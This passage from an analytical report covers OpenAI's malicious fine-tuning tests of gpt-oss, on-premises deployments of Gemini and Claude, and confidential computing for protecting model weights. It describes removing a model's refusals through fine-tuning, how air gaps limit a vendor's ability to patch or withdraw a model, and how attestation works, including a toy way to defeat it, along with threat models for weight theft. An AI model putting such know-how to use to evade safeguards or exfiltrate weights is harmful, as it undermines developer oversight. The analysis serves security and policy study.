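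The researchers then trained one version for biology, with a web browser, and another for cyberattacks. They trained the cyber version on 264 "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI published neither version, but compared both with its closed model o3 and three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

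The biology version answered written questions well but remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after extra training on this. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran separate tests and found that it performed similarly to o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

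Malicious training made little difference to cyber ability. The original model had never refused these exercises, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. No version completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve 75% of them. Someone searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live network would risk discovery.

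Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b stayed below High in both biology and cybersecurity, even after malicious fine-tuning.

This was a more demanding test than counting refusals, but it could still miss some of the danger because the training data were limited and the software around the model was simple. OpenAI had also removed hazardous biology from the original training data, and an attacker who put it back might achieve more than the researchers did. However, the researchers did not fine-tune the Chinese models for harm, so the study probably underestimates what an attacker could do with those, which would make gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

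### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review the method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. For example, it added a new laboratory troubleshooting test that was not available online and more training data on correcting procedures.

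METR (2025) published its own account of the review, which OpenAI had the right to approve under a non-disclosure agreement. METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study at OpenAI's request, but did not change its conclusions. The review was deliberately narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

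METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of these, while METR's table lists eight. METR was satisfied with OpenAI's response to five of the six it had marked as most urgent. The exception was its request for clear criteria for the High threshold. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" and later said it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them or its reasoning.

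This gap affects the study's main conclusion. Much of the reassurance comes from comparing gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had already placed below High. But METR notes that o3 had beaten the expert standard in three of four biology tests and fallen short only in ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures. Outsiders who do not know the criteria cannot tell how close o3 was to High, or how much a slightly better ProtocolQA score would have changed. Another outside recommendation was to leave ProtocolQA out of the thresholds because it reflects real laboratory work imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it as the only test that gave this kind of signal.

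METR also raised a case that the study did not cover. A biology start-up with more money than the attacker OpenAI assumed might retrain gpt-oss for legitimate research and publish the improved model. An attacker could then download it and would only have to remove its refusals.

### Comparing a release with models already available

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already download. It concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier, because on most tests at least one open-weight model already available to attackers scored about as high.

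OpenAI's gpt-oss would have looked like a larger step forward if it had been published in June 2025, before Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out. OpenAI at first compared it mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added the two newer models when they appeared during the work. Epoch AI dates Kimi K2 to 11 July and the Qwen3 reasoning model that OpenAI apparently used to 25 July, eleven days before the release of gpt-oss. By then SecureBio had finished its tests and had found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally ahead of R1. According to the model card, OpenAI's own follow-up tests then showed that Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking were competitive with the fine-tuned model.

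Alaga and Chen warned that many small increases in risk can add up, and open-weight models have advanced in small steps of this kind. Epoch AI's scores in the next table measure general ability, so they are only an indirect measure of dangerous ability.

| Open-weight model | Release | ECI score | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated version) | May 2025 | 142.2 | |
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 145.8 | 3.6 |
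| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 1.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | 1.7 |

The uncertainty range around each score is nine to eleven points wide, so each developer could have argued that its model was hardly distinguishable from the one before. In under a year, the five steps added up to 9.4 points, slightly more than the gap between gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI gave away, and GPT-5, the flagship it kept closed.

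Each release also changes the standard for the next one. Even without malicious training, gpt-oss scored significantly higher than all three Chinese models on OpenAI's new test of laboratory troubleshooting. Another developer could now publish a model with the same score and correctly say that it added no capability on this test that wasn't already openly available.

Under a stricter version of the rule, developers would publish only models that were no more dangerous than existing ones on any important test, so their releases could never raise the level of danger. But this version would be hard to apply when scores are so uncertain. And if one developer ignored it and published a much more dangerous model, the others could then release equally dangerous ones without breaking the rule.

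The worst-case study acknowledges the problem of small steps and recommends that developers also consider absolute risk. OpenAI did this by checking gpt-oss against the High threshold, but only OpenAI knows exactly where that threshold is. The study adds that even small open-weight models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace.

The available models have changed a good deal since that comparison. In 2025, gpt-oss could not complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks unaided. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. A developer that now compares a new open-weight model only with existing ones would have to include that ability in the baseline.

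## Closed models inside customers' data centres

OpenAI released gpt-oss as a free model that organisations could run on their own machines, but it kept GPT-5 and later flagship models on hosted servers. An organisation that wants a leading closed model on its own premises needs a vendor to install it. Google has sold Gemini this way since August 2025, and AWS added Claude and OpenAI's models to a similar product in December 2026. Both companies supply a working system with the model inside it, rather than a file of weights. The developer's remaining influence depends on who operates that system and whether it is connected to outside networks.

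### Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud

Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) is hardware and software that reproduces parts of Google's cloud on a customer's premises. On 9 April 2025, Google announced that it would offer Gemini on GDC. Shirodkar (2025), in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*, wrote that organisations that had to keep their data on-site had been unable to use the latest AI. He said "their only options have been open-source models and tools" and that most had to assemble the hardware and software themselves. Shirodkar runs GDC and was advertising it, but his remark shows that Google had open-source models and tools in mind as the competition.

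Customers order through Google's sales staff or a partner company, and can buy the servers, which contain Nvidia's AI chips, from Google or from another supplier such as Dell. An installation can range from a single server to hundreds of racks. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* also lists software for servers a company already owns, but presents it as a way to run other developers' models. To get Gemini, a customer apparently needs equipment that Google supplies or supports.

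Staff then use Gemini much as they would in the cloud, except that their requests go to a machine in the building. If a police analyst asks which burglaries in the past year involved a stolen van, for example, a search program finds the relevant case reports on the local network and adds them to the prompt, and Gemini answers from those. Shirodkar recommends this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, as a substitute for fine-tuning. It also suits Google, because the customer can adapt the system to its own work without changing the weights.

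The two versions of GDC differ most in how they are managed after installation. Google manages the hardware of the connected version, which needs regular contact with Google to keep running Gemini. The air-gapped version runs entirely inside the customer's security perimeter. Someone has to carry each update into the air-gapped site before the software can install it, although SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) mentions "zero-touch updates".

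Google finished the air-gapped version first, making it generally available on 27 August 2025 while the connected version was still in preview. This order fits poorly with the idea that competition takes away a developer's powers one at a time, since Google gave up its link to some customers before it had a finished product for customers who would accept a link. The US government had already authorised air-gapped GDC for Secret and Top Secret work, so Google had a product ready for buyers who could not use the connected version, which may explain the order.

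SiliconANGLE lists five early adopters: three Singaporean government agencies, the Japanese telephone company KDDI and the company Liquid C2. One of the agencies is the Home Team Science and Technology Agency, which develops technology for Singapore's police and emergency services. The agency's chief AI officer said that Gemini on GDC "will allow us to bridge the gap" between local data and new AI. The future tense suggests that the agency had chosen the product but was not yet relying on it. The list is good evidence that governments wanted an on-site Gemini in 2025, but weaker evidence of how much they used it.

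### How far an air-gapped model falls behind

At launch, GDC offered Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google Cloud's current overview of the product gives no version numbers, so it does not show how far the on-site models are now behind those in the cloud. Google released Gemini 3 Pro only twelve weeks after the air-gapped launch, and a customer that had just installed Gemini 2.5 Pro would have needed another delivery to get it.

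The customer's own habits set a minimum delay. Let T be the number of months between deliveries and A the number of months the customer takes to test and approve each one. Even if every delivery contains the newest model in Google's cloud, the version in use is between A and A + T months old, with an average of

A + T/2.

| Time between deliveries | Time for approval | Average delay | Longest delay |
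|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 weeks | 1 month | 1.5 months |
| 3 months | 1 month | 2.5 months | 4 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |

A cautious ministry in the last row would be about six months behind on average, close to the lag that Epoch AI and AISI measured for the best open-weight models. Switching to an open-weight model would not give the ministry a newer model, because it would have to wait for the same deliveries and approvals. The open-weight lag of four to seven months would add to the six-month delay, leaving the ministry ten to thirteen months behind the best hosted models. Air-gapped Gemini can therefore keep its lead over open-weight models even when it is old, provided Google supplies its newest version each time.

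### Gemini in another company's building

Since April 2026, customers without a data centre have also been able to use GDC. Cirrascale, a cloud company that rents out AI hardware, runs Gemini on GDC in its own data centres, either connected or air-gapped. TechIntelPro's *Cirrascale Brings Gemini On-Premises via Google Distributed Cloud* (2026), a press release, calls this "on-premises", although the premises are Cirrascale's and not the customer's. Cirrascale supplies hardware configured for Gemini, tunes performance and provides support.

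This would not satisfy a law firm whose clients insist that their files stay in its building, but it might suit a university that wants its data on separate machines and has nowhere to put them. Cirrascale claims that regulated organisations no longer have to choose between control of their data and the most advanced AI, but for customers in its data centres that is true only if they trust Cirrascale as well as Google. The involvement of a third company also complicates any withdrawal of the model, because Google would need Cirrascale's help to remove Gemini from an air-gapped installation there. Google would at least be dealing with a business partner rather than a foreign ministry.

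### Ordering an AI Factory from AWS

AWS launched AI Factories on 2 December 2025, a year before it offered Claude on them. They combine Nvidia chips or Amazon's own Trainium AI chips with networking, storage and AWS software such as Bedrock. In TechTarget's *AWS AI Factories target hybrid cloud AI infrastructure*, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, compares an AI Factory to a private AWS region. A region is a group of data centres from which AWS serves one part of the world.

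The customer deals mainly with AWS. AWS (2025) advertised at the launch that customers get access to leading models without negotiating a separate contract with each developer. The customer provides the space, electricity and cooling, and AWS installs everything else. AWS estimates that installation takes three to six months after the customer hands over a finished data centre, depending on the design and the supply of parts. A bank that wanted to use Claude this way would wait longer if it first had to bring in more electricity.

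AWS also operates the installation. The customer and AWS agree on the nationality and security clearance of the operating staff, according to *Claude on-premises* (Cornelißen, 2026). A ministry could, for instance, ask for citizens of its own country. AWS may find it hard to provide such staff in many countries at once. Larry Carvalho, a consultant, told TechTarget that AWS would need people on site to install and repair the machines. Partner companies already install Outposts, an older AWS product for customers' sites, but he thought some customers would prefer Amazon's own employees.

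An AI Factory depends on Amazon's cloud. It belongs to a "parent" region elsewhere, and the customer's administrator uses that region's ordinary control panel to decide which accounts may use the factory. HeadTopics' *AWSがAnthropicやOpenAIのAIモデルをオンプレミスで提供開始、自社のデータセンター内で最先端AIを実行可能に* (2026) describes a diagram of the system published by Anthropic. In the diagram, Claude and its automatic safety checks run at the customer's site, and prompts, answers and any stored data stay there, while management and software updates pass through the parent region.

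For example, a programmer at a bank could ask Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to find the cause of a failed payment. The tool would send the relevant source code to chips in the bank's own data centre, which would return the answer. Business Quarter notes that data stay in the factory unless the customer connects its work to services in an outside region. If the bank's programmers saved Claude's answers in a database in Frankfurt, the answers would leave the building even though the model stayed there.

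### Claude and OpenAI's models on AI Factories

Amazon dates its announcement of on-site Claude to 2 December 2026, but EconoTimes' *AWS and Anthropic Offer On-Site Claude to Enterprise Customers* (2026) reported it a day earlier. Amazon described the offering as the first time Claude had run inside customers' own data centres. Claude Code, the office assistant Claude Cowork and the ordinary chat program can all use the on-site models.

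Customers can choose from the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku families. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Fable will also be available, but only in a limited number of regions, so buyers who want it should check that their region has it before ordering hardware.

DonanımHaber reports that new Claude models arrive on-site as AWS introduces them in its cloud regions. This suggests a much shorter delay than in an air-gapped room, though neither AWS nor Anthropic has promised delivery within a set number of days. Limited hardware could still delay a customer's switch to a new model. In the cloud, a bank can send the same thousand loan applications to an old and a new model and compare the results before it switches. To do this on-site, it needs enough chips to run both. A bank that bought only enough for the old model would have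 to order more chips, stop the old model during the test or run the test in the cloud with invented applications.

ENTER.CO and Business Quarter report that OpenAI's models are also coming to AI Factories, with availability that varies by country, but neither specifies which models. OpenAI (2026) announced during the same conference that AWS customers could build with GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock and that eligible customers could get a model specialised in cybersecurity. Those offers apply to Bedrock in general. As with Fable, a model in Amazon's cloud may not be available at every customer's site, so Astra may not be either.

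### Interested customers and working installations

Amazon described Akbank, Forlex and Petrobras as "looking to" bring Claude on-premises, but Wheatley wrote that Akbank "is using" the service for customer support and risk management. Amazon's wording is more likely to be right. If a bank were already running Claude on-site, Amazon would probably have said so, since the news would have helped it. DonanımHaber, a technology site in Turkey, where Akbank is based, also describes the bank as a potential user. Wheatley may have mistaken an Akbank executive's comments about what Claude could do for customer requests and risk management for a description of current work.

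Petrobras is still studying whether the idea is technically feasible. Forlex's interest depends on whether it or the law firms that buy its software will pay for a data centre full of AI chips. Cornelißen points out that Amazon named no European customer, although European companies and governments often complain about depending on American technology.

A customer that already has an AI Factory might get Claude sooner than one that has yet to install one. The Saudi company Humain is one candidate, but Amazon has not announced that Humain will use Claude. Humain also wants to sell computing power to others. AWS lets a customer share its factory with a "trusted community" of its choosing, such as the agencies of one government. If customers like Humain offered Claude to many outside companies, on-site deployment would start to resemble another form of hosting, with an extra company between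 the developer and the model's users.

Buyers still do not know the price, and KBY Technologies' *Claude On Premises* (2026) reported that AWS had not yet announced availability in the United Kingdom. These gaps are normal for a product sold through negotiation, but they mean the December announcement shows what AWS and Anthropic are willing to offer, not yet how many customers will accept it.

### Microsoft and suppliers of similar infrastructure

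Microsoft has also put an OpenAI model on customers' machines, but that model is open-weight. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it announced that Microsoft would offer a version of gpt-oss-20b for Windows computers through a program called Foundry Local. The model runs without a server, and OpenAI has no more control over it than over any other download. The private environments that Microsoft's chief executive recommends, by contrast, run in the cloud.

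TechTarget names Oracle, HPE, Lenovo, Broadcom, IBM and Dell as sellers of products similar to AWS's AI Factories. Steven Dickens, an analyst it quotes, said Dell, Lenovo and HPE had already focused on on-premises AI for two years. Their experience helps a customer that needs servers, but the customer also needs a model to run on them. It can download an open-weight model or buy a licence from a company such as Cohere. AI Factories did not offer Claude either until December 2026. Adding it gave AWS a model that a rival with equally good machines could not supply without Anthropic's agreement.

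### The offers compared

The table includes Cohere's North and gpt-oss for comparison, because their customers hold the weights. "Delay" is how long the on-site model lags behind the same developer's hosted version.

| Offer | Connection | Operator | Models | Delay | How the vendor could withdraw a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini on GDC, connected | Constant contact with Google | Google manages the hardware | Gemini | Google Cloud's overview gives no figure | Decline the attestation, after which Gemini stops |
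| Gemini on GDC, air-gapped | None | Staff inside the customer's perimeter | Gemini, starting with 2.5 Flash and Pro | At least the wait for delivery and approval | Ask the customer to remove it |
| Gemini at Cirrascale | Either of the above | Cirrascale, using Google's system | Gemini | As for the version of GDC | As for the version of GDC, with Cirrascale's help if air-gapped |
| Claude on AWS AI Factories | Link to a parent region | AWS | Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, with Fable in some places | New models follow AWS's cloud regions | Through AWS, presumably over the link |
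| OpenAI's models on AWS AI Factories | Link to a parent region | AWS | Vary by country | No figure announced | Through AWS, presumably over the link |
| Cohere's North | Connected or air-gapped | The customer | A variant of Command | Depends on when the customer installs new versions | Refuse to renew the contract |
| gpt-oss-20b on Foundry Local | None needed after the download | The user | gpt-oss-20b | None, since the weights are the same everywhere | Impossible for existing copies |

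Google develops Gemini and controls the system it runs on, so it can withdraw the model from a connected customer by itself. Anthropic has to rely on AWS to withdraw its model at every site, which adds a step, though the two companies presumably have an agreement about this.

An agency that lost Gemini could keep using the same equipment with a less capable open-weight model, because GDC can also run Google's open-weight Gemma models and models that customers bring themselves. This makes a withdrawal less damaging for the customer and the threat of one less effective.

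### Why an air gap matters more than the location

Suppose Akbank used Claude through Bedrock in an AWS data centre abroad, then moved the same work to an AI Factory in its own building. Little would change for Anthropic. Amazon gives model developers no access to customers' prompts and answers in either place. AWS would operate the machines before and after the move, and could still install a new version or stop an old one. Automatic checks on requests could run in both places. The main difference is that the weights would be in Akbank's building, which matters if the hardware's security fails.

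If a government ordered a developer to stop all foreign use of a model, as the United States did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the developer could block hosted customers almost at once. If the model ran on a system like connected GDC, the vendor could decline to renew its attestation, and the model should stop after about half an hour. At an AI Factory, AWS could presumably stop it through the parent region. In an air-gapped room in Singapore, the model would keep running. The developer could ask the agency there to delete it, but could not force the agency to comply and might not be able to check whether the agency had deleted it.

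The same obstacle delays repairs. If the developer discovers a simple prompt that defeats the model's safety training, it can correct the hosted version that day. The cautious ministry in the earlier table, with two deliveries a year and three months for each approval, would get the correction six months later on average. An emergency delivery would be faster, but the ministry might reasonably refuse to put untested software on a secret network.

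A vendor could keep some control by issuing licences that expire. If licences last twelve months and the vendor decides at a random moment to withdraw the model, the model will run for another six months on average. Shorter licences would reduce this time but make the product less attractive. A defence ministry that chose an air gap so that its systems would work in a war is unlikely to accept a model that stops working unless the vendor supplies a new code every 30 days.

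The vendor's control also depends on what a connected machine does when somebody unplugs the network cable. Gemini on connected GDC stops, so the customer cannot escape a withdrawal by cutting the link. Cornelißen found that neither AWS nor Anthropic describes a way to run an AI Factory entirely without a network. That leaves open how long Claude would keep running after it loses contact. If it stops soon afterwards, AWS has much the same power as Google. If it runs for days or longer, a customer could ignore a withdrawal, at least for a time, by unplugging the cable and making its installation air-gapped.

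An air gap has some advantages for safety. A model with no outside connection cannot attack computers on the internet by itself, though a person can still take the code it writes to a connected computer. Remote hackers also have no direct route to the weights. The buyers of air-gapped systems are mostly governments and large institutions, which a vendor can vet before the sale. But once the system is running, the vendor cannot respond if the customer changes its behaviour or comes under a new government.

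For some customers, this is the reason to want an air gap. Cornelißen distinguishes between whether a vendor can see a customer's data and whether the customer can carry on if the vendor no longer wants to supply it, or is no longer allowed to. He thinks AI Factories protect data much better than the cloud does but do not solve the problem of continuity, for which he recommends open-weight models. Amazon now sells to customers with either concern. It released its own open model, Ergo, in the same week that it announced on-site Claude. Anthropic has also made a smaller concession. Since November 2026, customers have been able to run its agent-management software in their own networks with a model of their choice, so they can use Anthropic's tools but keep working without Claude.

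## Keeping weights secret on hardware at the customer's site

Once a bank installs an AI Factory with Claude on it, the weights are in a building that Anthropic does not control. A contract can forbid the bank to copy them, but it cannot stop a burglar or a bribed technician. Vendors therefore rely on confidential computing. Only an encrypted copy of the weights is stored in the building, and the server receives the key only after attestation has shown which software it is running.

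### From an encrypted file to a running model

Encrypting the file is not enough, because no server can run a large model at a useful speed while the weights stay encrypted. It has to decrypt them somewhere. Confidential computing provides a protected part of the processor and memory for this, called a trusted execution environment. Designs differ in detail, but a typical one works like this:

1. The developer encrypts and signs the weights before they leave its own systems. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes the resulting package as inert until it reaches a verified environment.
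2. When the server at the customer's site starts, a security chip calculates a fingerprint of each piece of software before that software runs. Engineers call this fingerprint a measurement.
3. A key server, which the developer or vendor controls, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the measurements and the random number together, using a private key that never leaves the chip, and the server returns the result as its attestation.
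4. The key server checks the signature and compares the measurements with a list of approved software. If they match, it sends the decryption key in a form that only this protected environment can open.
5. The server decrypts the weights inside protected memory.
6. Staff send prompts over an encrypted connection, and the model answers them.
7. When the server shuts down, it erases the key and the decrypted weights. Only the encrypted file remains on disk, and the server must pass attestation again before it can use it.

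The protected memory in step 5 has to cover both the GPU, which runs the large model, and the ordinary processor beside it, which runs the program that handles the weights and the prompts. If only the GPU were protected, an administrator could copy the weights on their way to it. Protecting only the processor would also fail because, as Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* points out, the weights pass through the GPU's memory too. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) identifies Nvidia's H100 as the first GPU to support confidential computing.

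A company other than the developer can check the attestation. Cohere uses a service run by Intel to do this for its Model Vault Encrypted product. Cohere doesn't have to build its own service, but Intel's staff and systems also have to be trustworthy.

### How altered software fails the check

Suppose an administrator at a bank wants a copy of the weights and alters the operating system to save the contents of memory to a disk. Real measurements have dozens of digits, but this example uses three-digit arithmetic to show how the check works. The firmware's number is 412, the operating system's is 87, and the number for the program that runs the model is 655. Starting from zero, the chip multiplies its previous result by 7, adds the number for the next piece of software and keeps the last three digits. The alteration changes the operating system's number from 87 to 88.

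| Software | Approved version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 412 | 412 |
| Operating system | 7 × 412 + 87 = 2,971, so 971 | 7 × 412 + 88 = 2,972, so 972 |
| Program that runs the model | 7 × 971 + 655 = 7,452, so 452 | 7 × 972 + 655 = 7,459, so 459 |

The key server requires 452 but receives 459, so it sends no key and the administrator has only an encrypted file. Changing 459 to 452 in the attestation would invalidate the signature. An attestation from before the alteration would also fail, because it would contain an old random number.

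The administrator could defeat this toy version by also changing the last program so that its number fell from 655 to 648. The result would be 452 again, and the key server would release the key. Real systems use cryptographic hash functions, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a second change that cancels out the first.

A correct measurement shows that the server is running the approved software, but that software may have a flaw that lets an outsider read the weights, and its measurement would still be 452. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* lists vulnerable inference code and a compromised administrator of the key server among the dangers that its design does not remove. Someone who controlled the key server could add 459 to the approved list, and the altered machine would then pass.

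### What an air gap changes

These checks could run over an AI Factory's link to its parent region, so the key server could be in a different country from the weights. In an air-gapped installation, the key server must be in the same building as the weights, or the key must arrive in a tamper-resistant device.

The comparison still works without a network, and 459 still fails. But the encrypted weights and the means of unlocking them are now in the same place, so a thief only has to break into one room instead of defeating both a server in Ankara and another in Frankfurt.

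Changes to the list of approved software face the same delays as other updates. If the vendor discovers that version 452 leaks the weights, it can remove 452 from the list, and a connected server running that version fails its next check. At the cautious air-gapped ministry described earlier, 452 could continue to unlock the weights for up to nine months.

An expiry date on the key would limit this period, but only if the customer cannot set the machine's clock back. The vendor also cannot see when an air-gapped server fails attestation, because the failures are recorded only in the customer's own logs. If a connected server failed fifty times in one night, the vendor would presumably be alarmed.

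### Hiding data from the vendor and weights from the customer

Confidential computing can hide a customer's data from the vendor and the vendor's weights from the customer. Announcements tend to treat these as one promise, but Nvidia separates them in a design it offers to companies that build such systems. In it, the model provider keeps exclusive control of the weights and source code, while the customer controls which inputs enter, where the answers go and what operational data the system may log.

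*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that a thief would have to break the same protections to steal the weights as to read users' queries. This is right for a remote hacker, but the queries also have to be hidden from the company that manages the machine, and the weights from the customer, who has much more physical access to it. If Amazon manages a machine at a bank, it does so mostly from a distance, and its technicians visit under the bank's supervision. The bank owns the building, and its staff could spend a whole weekend alone with the machine.

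AWS clearly makes the promise about customer data. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (2026) claims that its Nitro v7 hardware provides "Zero Operator Access" for Trainium and Nvidia chips. Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* (2026) describes Nitro v7 as a new generation of network cards that take over networking from a server's main processor. The cards are part of the Nitro System, which also includes a security chip and the software that divides a server into isolated virtual machines.

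The "operator" in "Zero Operator Access" is AWS. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* states that no AWS system or person can log in to the underlying machines or read the memory of a customer's servers. It then explains how customers can set up their servers to shut out their own administrators as well, which would be unnecessary if Zero Operator Access already excluded everyone. The phrase alone therefore does not promise that a bank's staff cannot reach Claude's weights.

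Some indirect evidence suggests that AWS protects the weights too. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* reproduces an AWS article about part of Bedrock, the service that also delivers Claude to AI Factories. The article states that signed attestation backs the services that handle model weights. Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Nitro v7 was one reason Anthropic agreed to let Claude run outside its usual environments. Anthropic would hardly have needed new hardware if its only concern had been the privacy of a bank's prompts. But Cornelißen found no public statement about who owns the weights in an AI Factory.

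Google and its chip supplier, Nvidia, have made both promises for Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud. When Google announced the product in April 2025, Nvidia said that its confidential computing would keep customers' prompts private and let model owners guard against unauthorised access and tampering. In connected deployments, Gemini stops working after 30 minutes without contact with Google. This rule mainly protects the model, because a bank does not need Google to shut the model down to keep its own data secret from Google.

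Red Hat, citing Anthropic's work, argues that attestation should be mutual. The developer needs to know that the weights are going into a genuine protected environment, and the customer needs to know that the environment does not leak its prompts. The second check is difficult when the developer keeps its source code secret. A bank may receive proof that the server is running version 452, but if it cannot read that version's code, it cannot tell whether the program stores its prompts.

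*OpenPcc* (2026) similarly criticises Private AI Compute, a separate Google service, because outsiders can inspect neither its source code nor the finished program. An independent auditor could read the code under a confidentiality agreement and publish the measurement of the version it had checked. Cornelißen looked for an independent audit of Zero Operator Access and found none. AWS (2026) offers a mathematical proof that its isolation software lets no unauthorised information pass between virtual machines, and service terms that make the limits on its operators legally binding. The proof is valuable against hackers who rent a neighbouring virtual machine, but it concerns software and would not protect against someone who opened the server.

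### Anthropic's security requirements

In its summary of the announcement, Amazon says that AWS "meets the security requirements set by Anthropic" but does not say what they are. The claim is hard to assess without knowing them, because a requirement to keep out ordinary criminals would be much easier to meet than one to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

Anthropic's published work gives some idea of what it might have asked for. In June 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, since renamed Irregular, published *Confidential Inference Systems*, a paper on design principles and security risks. Irregular describes the aim as protecting both the model's weights and users' data. The paper does not set a standard that AWS could pass or fail, and *OpenPcc* calls it a high-level overview without an implementation that others could deploy.

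The 2025 version of Anthropic's safety policy was closer to a set of requirements. It required security for the company's more dangerous models that would stop most attackers, including criminal groups, and called for documentation of how a model would meet this standard in a partner's environment. The standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted Anthropic. If AWS had to meet a similar standard, its design could satisfy Anthropic and still be vulnerable to a skilled technician inside a customer's data centre.

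One of Anthropic's measures from that period, a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that held its weights, would also do less at a customer's site. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters fills 1 terabyte. Hardwareluxx gives the top speed of a Nitro v7 card as 1.6 terabits per second, which is enough to move the whole file in five seconds. A server that produces 10,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, needs to send out only 40 kilobytes a second. If the system allowed no more than that, stealing the file would take about 289 days. The limit is a good defence against a remote hacker, but somebody in the building who got hold of the decrypted weights could carry them out on a drive.

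### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the American research institute RAND, gave companies a common scale for such threats. It described 38 ways to attack a model's weights and defined five security levels by the attackers each should probably stop. The last column of the table below gives invented examples of how each kind of attack might look at a customer's site.

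| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their approximate resources | Example on-site |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A few days and $1,000 | An employee tries to copy the file out of curiosity |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks and $10,000 | A freelance hacker gets into the bank's network |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months and $1 million | A gang bribes a maintenance worker |
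| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year and $10 million | A foreign service places an agent on the data centre's staff |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion | The government that bought the system takes it apart in its own laboratory |

Encrypting the file is enough to stop the employee at SL1. Attestation should also stop the hacker at SL2, even one who gets an administrator's password, as long as the approved software has no serious flaw. From SL3 upwards, the attacker may have someone with physical access to the machine.

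RAND's report urged developers to adopt confidential computing and to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely controlled systems. An on-premises product follows the first recommendation but departs from the second. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* calls confidential computing an important step for developers trying to reach SL5. That claim is easier to accept for a developer's own data centre, where the developer controls the guards and cameras, than for a ministry's.

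### Attackers with physical access

In 2025 and 2026, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat some of the protections of confidential computing. Intel and AMD, whose processors the researchers studied in 2025, replied that these features are not meant to prevent such attacks. The makers had been open about this limit. Nvidia's documentation excludes physical attacks, as well as side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from signs such as timing. Cohere's *Security Model* lists attacks that need deep physical access as a remaining risk.

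This reply is reasonable for a cloud company, which can keep strangers away from its machines. It is much less reassuring for Anthropic or Google when the customer controls physical access to the hardware. The findings do not show that AWS's design has the same weaknesses, since AWS uses its own security hardware. But AWS would need to show that its design resists someone with tools and time, and it can't do that with a proof about software or a rule about its own staff.

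Vendors can also seal the cabinets, install sensors that erase the keys when somebody opens one, and send their own technicians to do repairs. At a connected site, they can investigate when a server unexpectedly goes offline. Most customers also have strong reasons not to cheat. A bank caught copying Claude would face a lawsuit and probably questions from its regulator. At a bank, the technical defences and legal risks together seem strong against everyone except a well-funded insider or a state. A government that bought an air-gapped system could have its own specialists examine it in private, and might not fear a court. A vendor selling to such a government should probably assume that the protections would only delay a theft.

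### Why the number of sites matters

Each new site gives thieves another place to try. Suppose every site has the same probability p of losing the weights in a given year, and that what happens at one site has no effect on the others. A site avoids theft with probability 1 − p, and all n sites avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one theft is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Yearly chance of theft at each site | 1 site | 10 sites | 100 sites | 500 sites |
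|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39.4% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.3% |

The last column also gives the chance of at least one theft across 100 sites over five years. All the copies are the same, so a single theft exposes the weights. To keep the total risk at 1% a year across 100 sites, a developer has to keep the risk at each site to about 0.01% a year.

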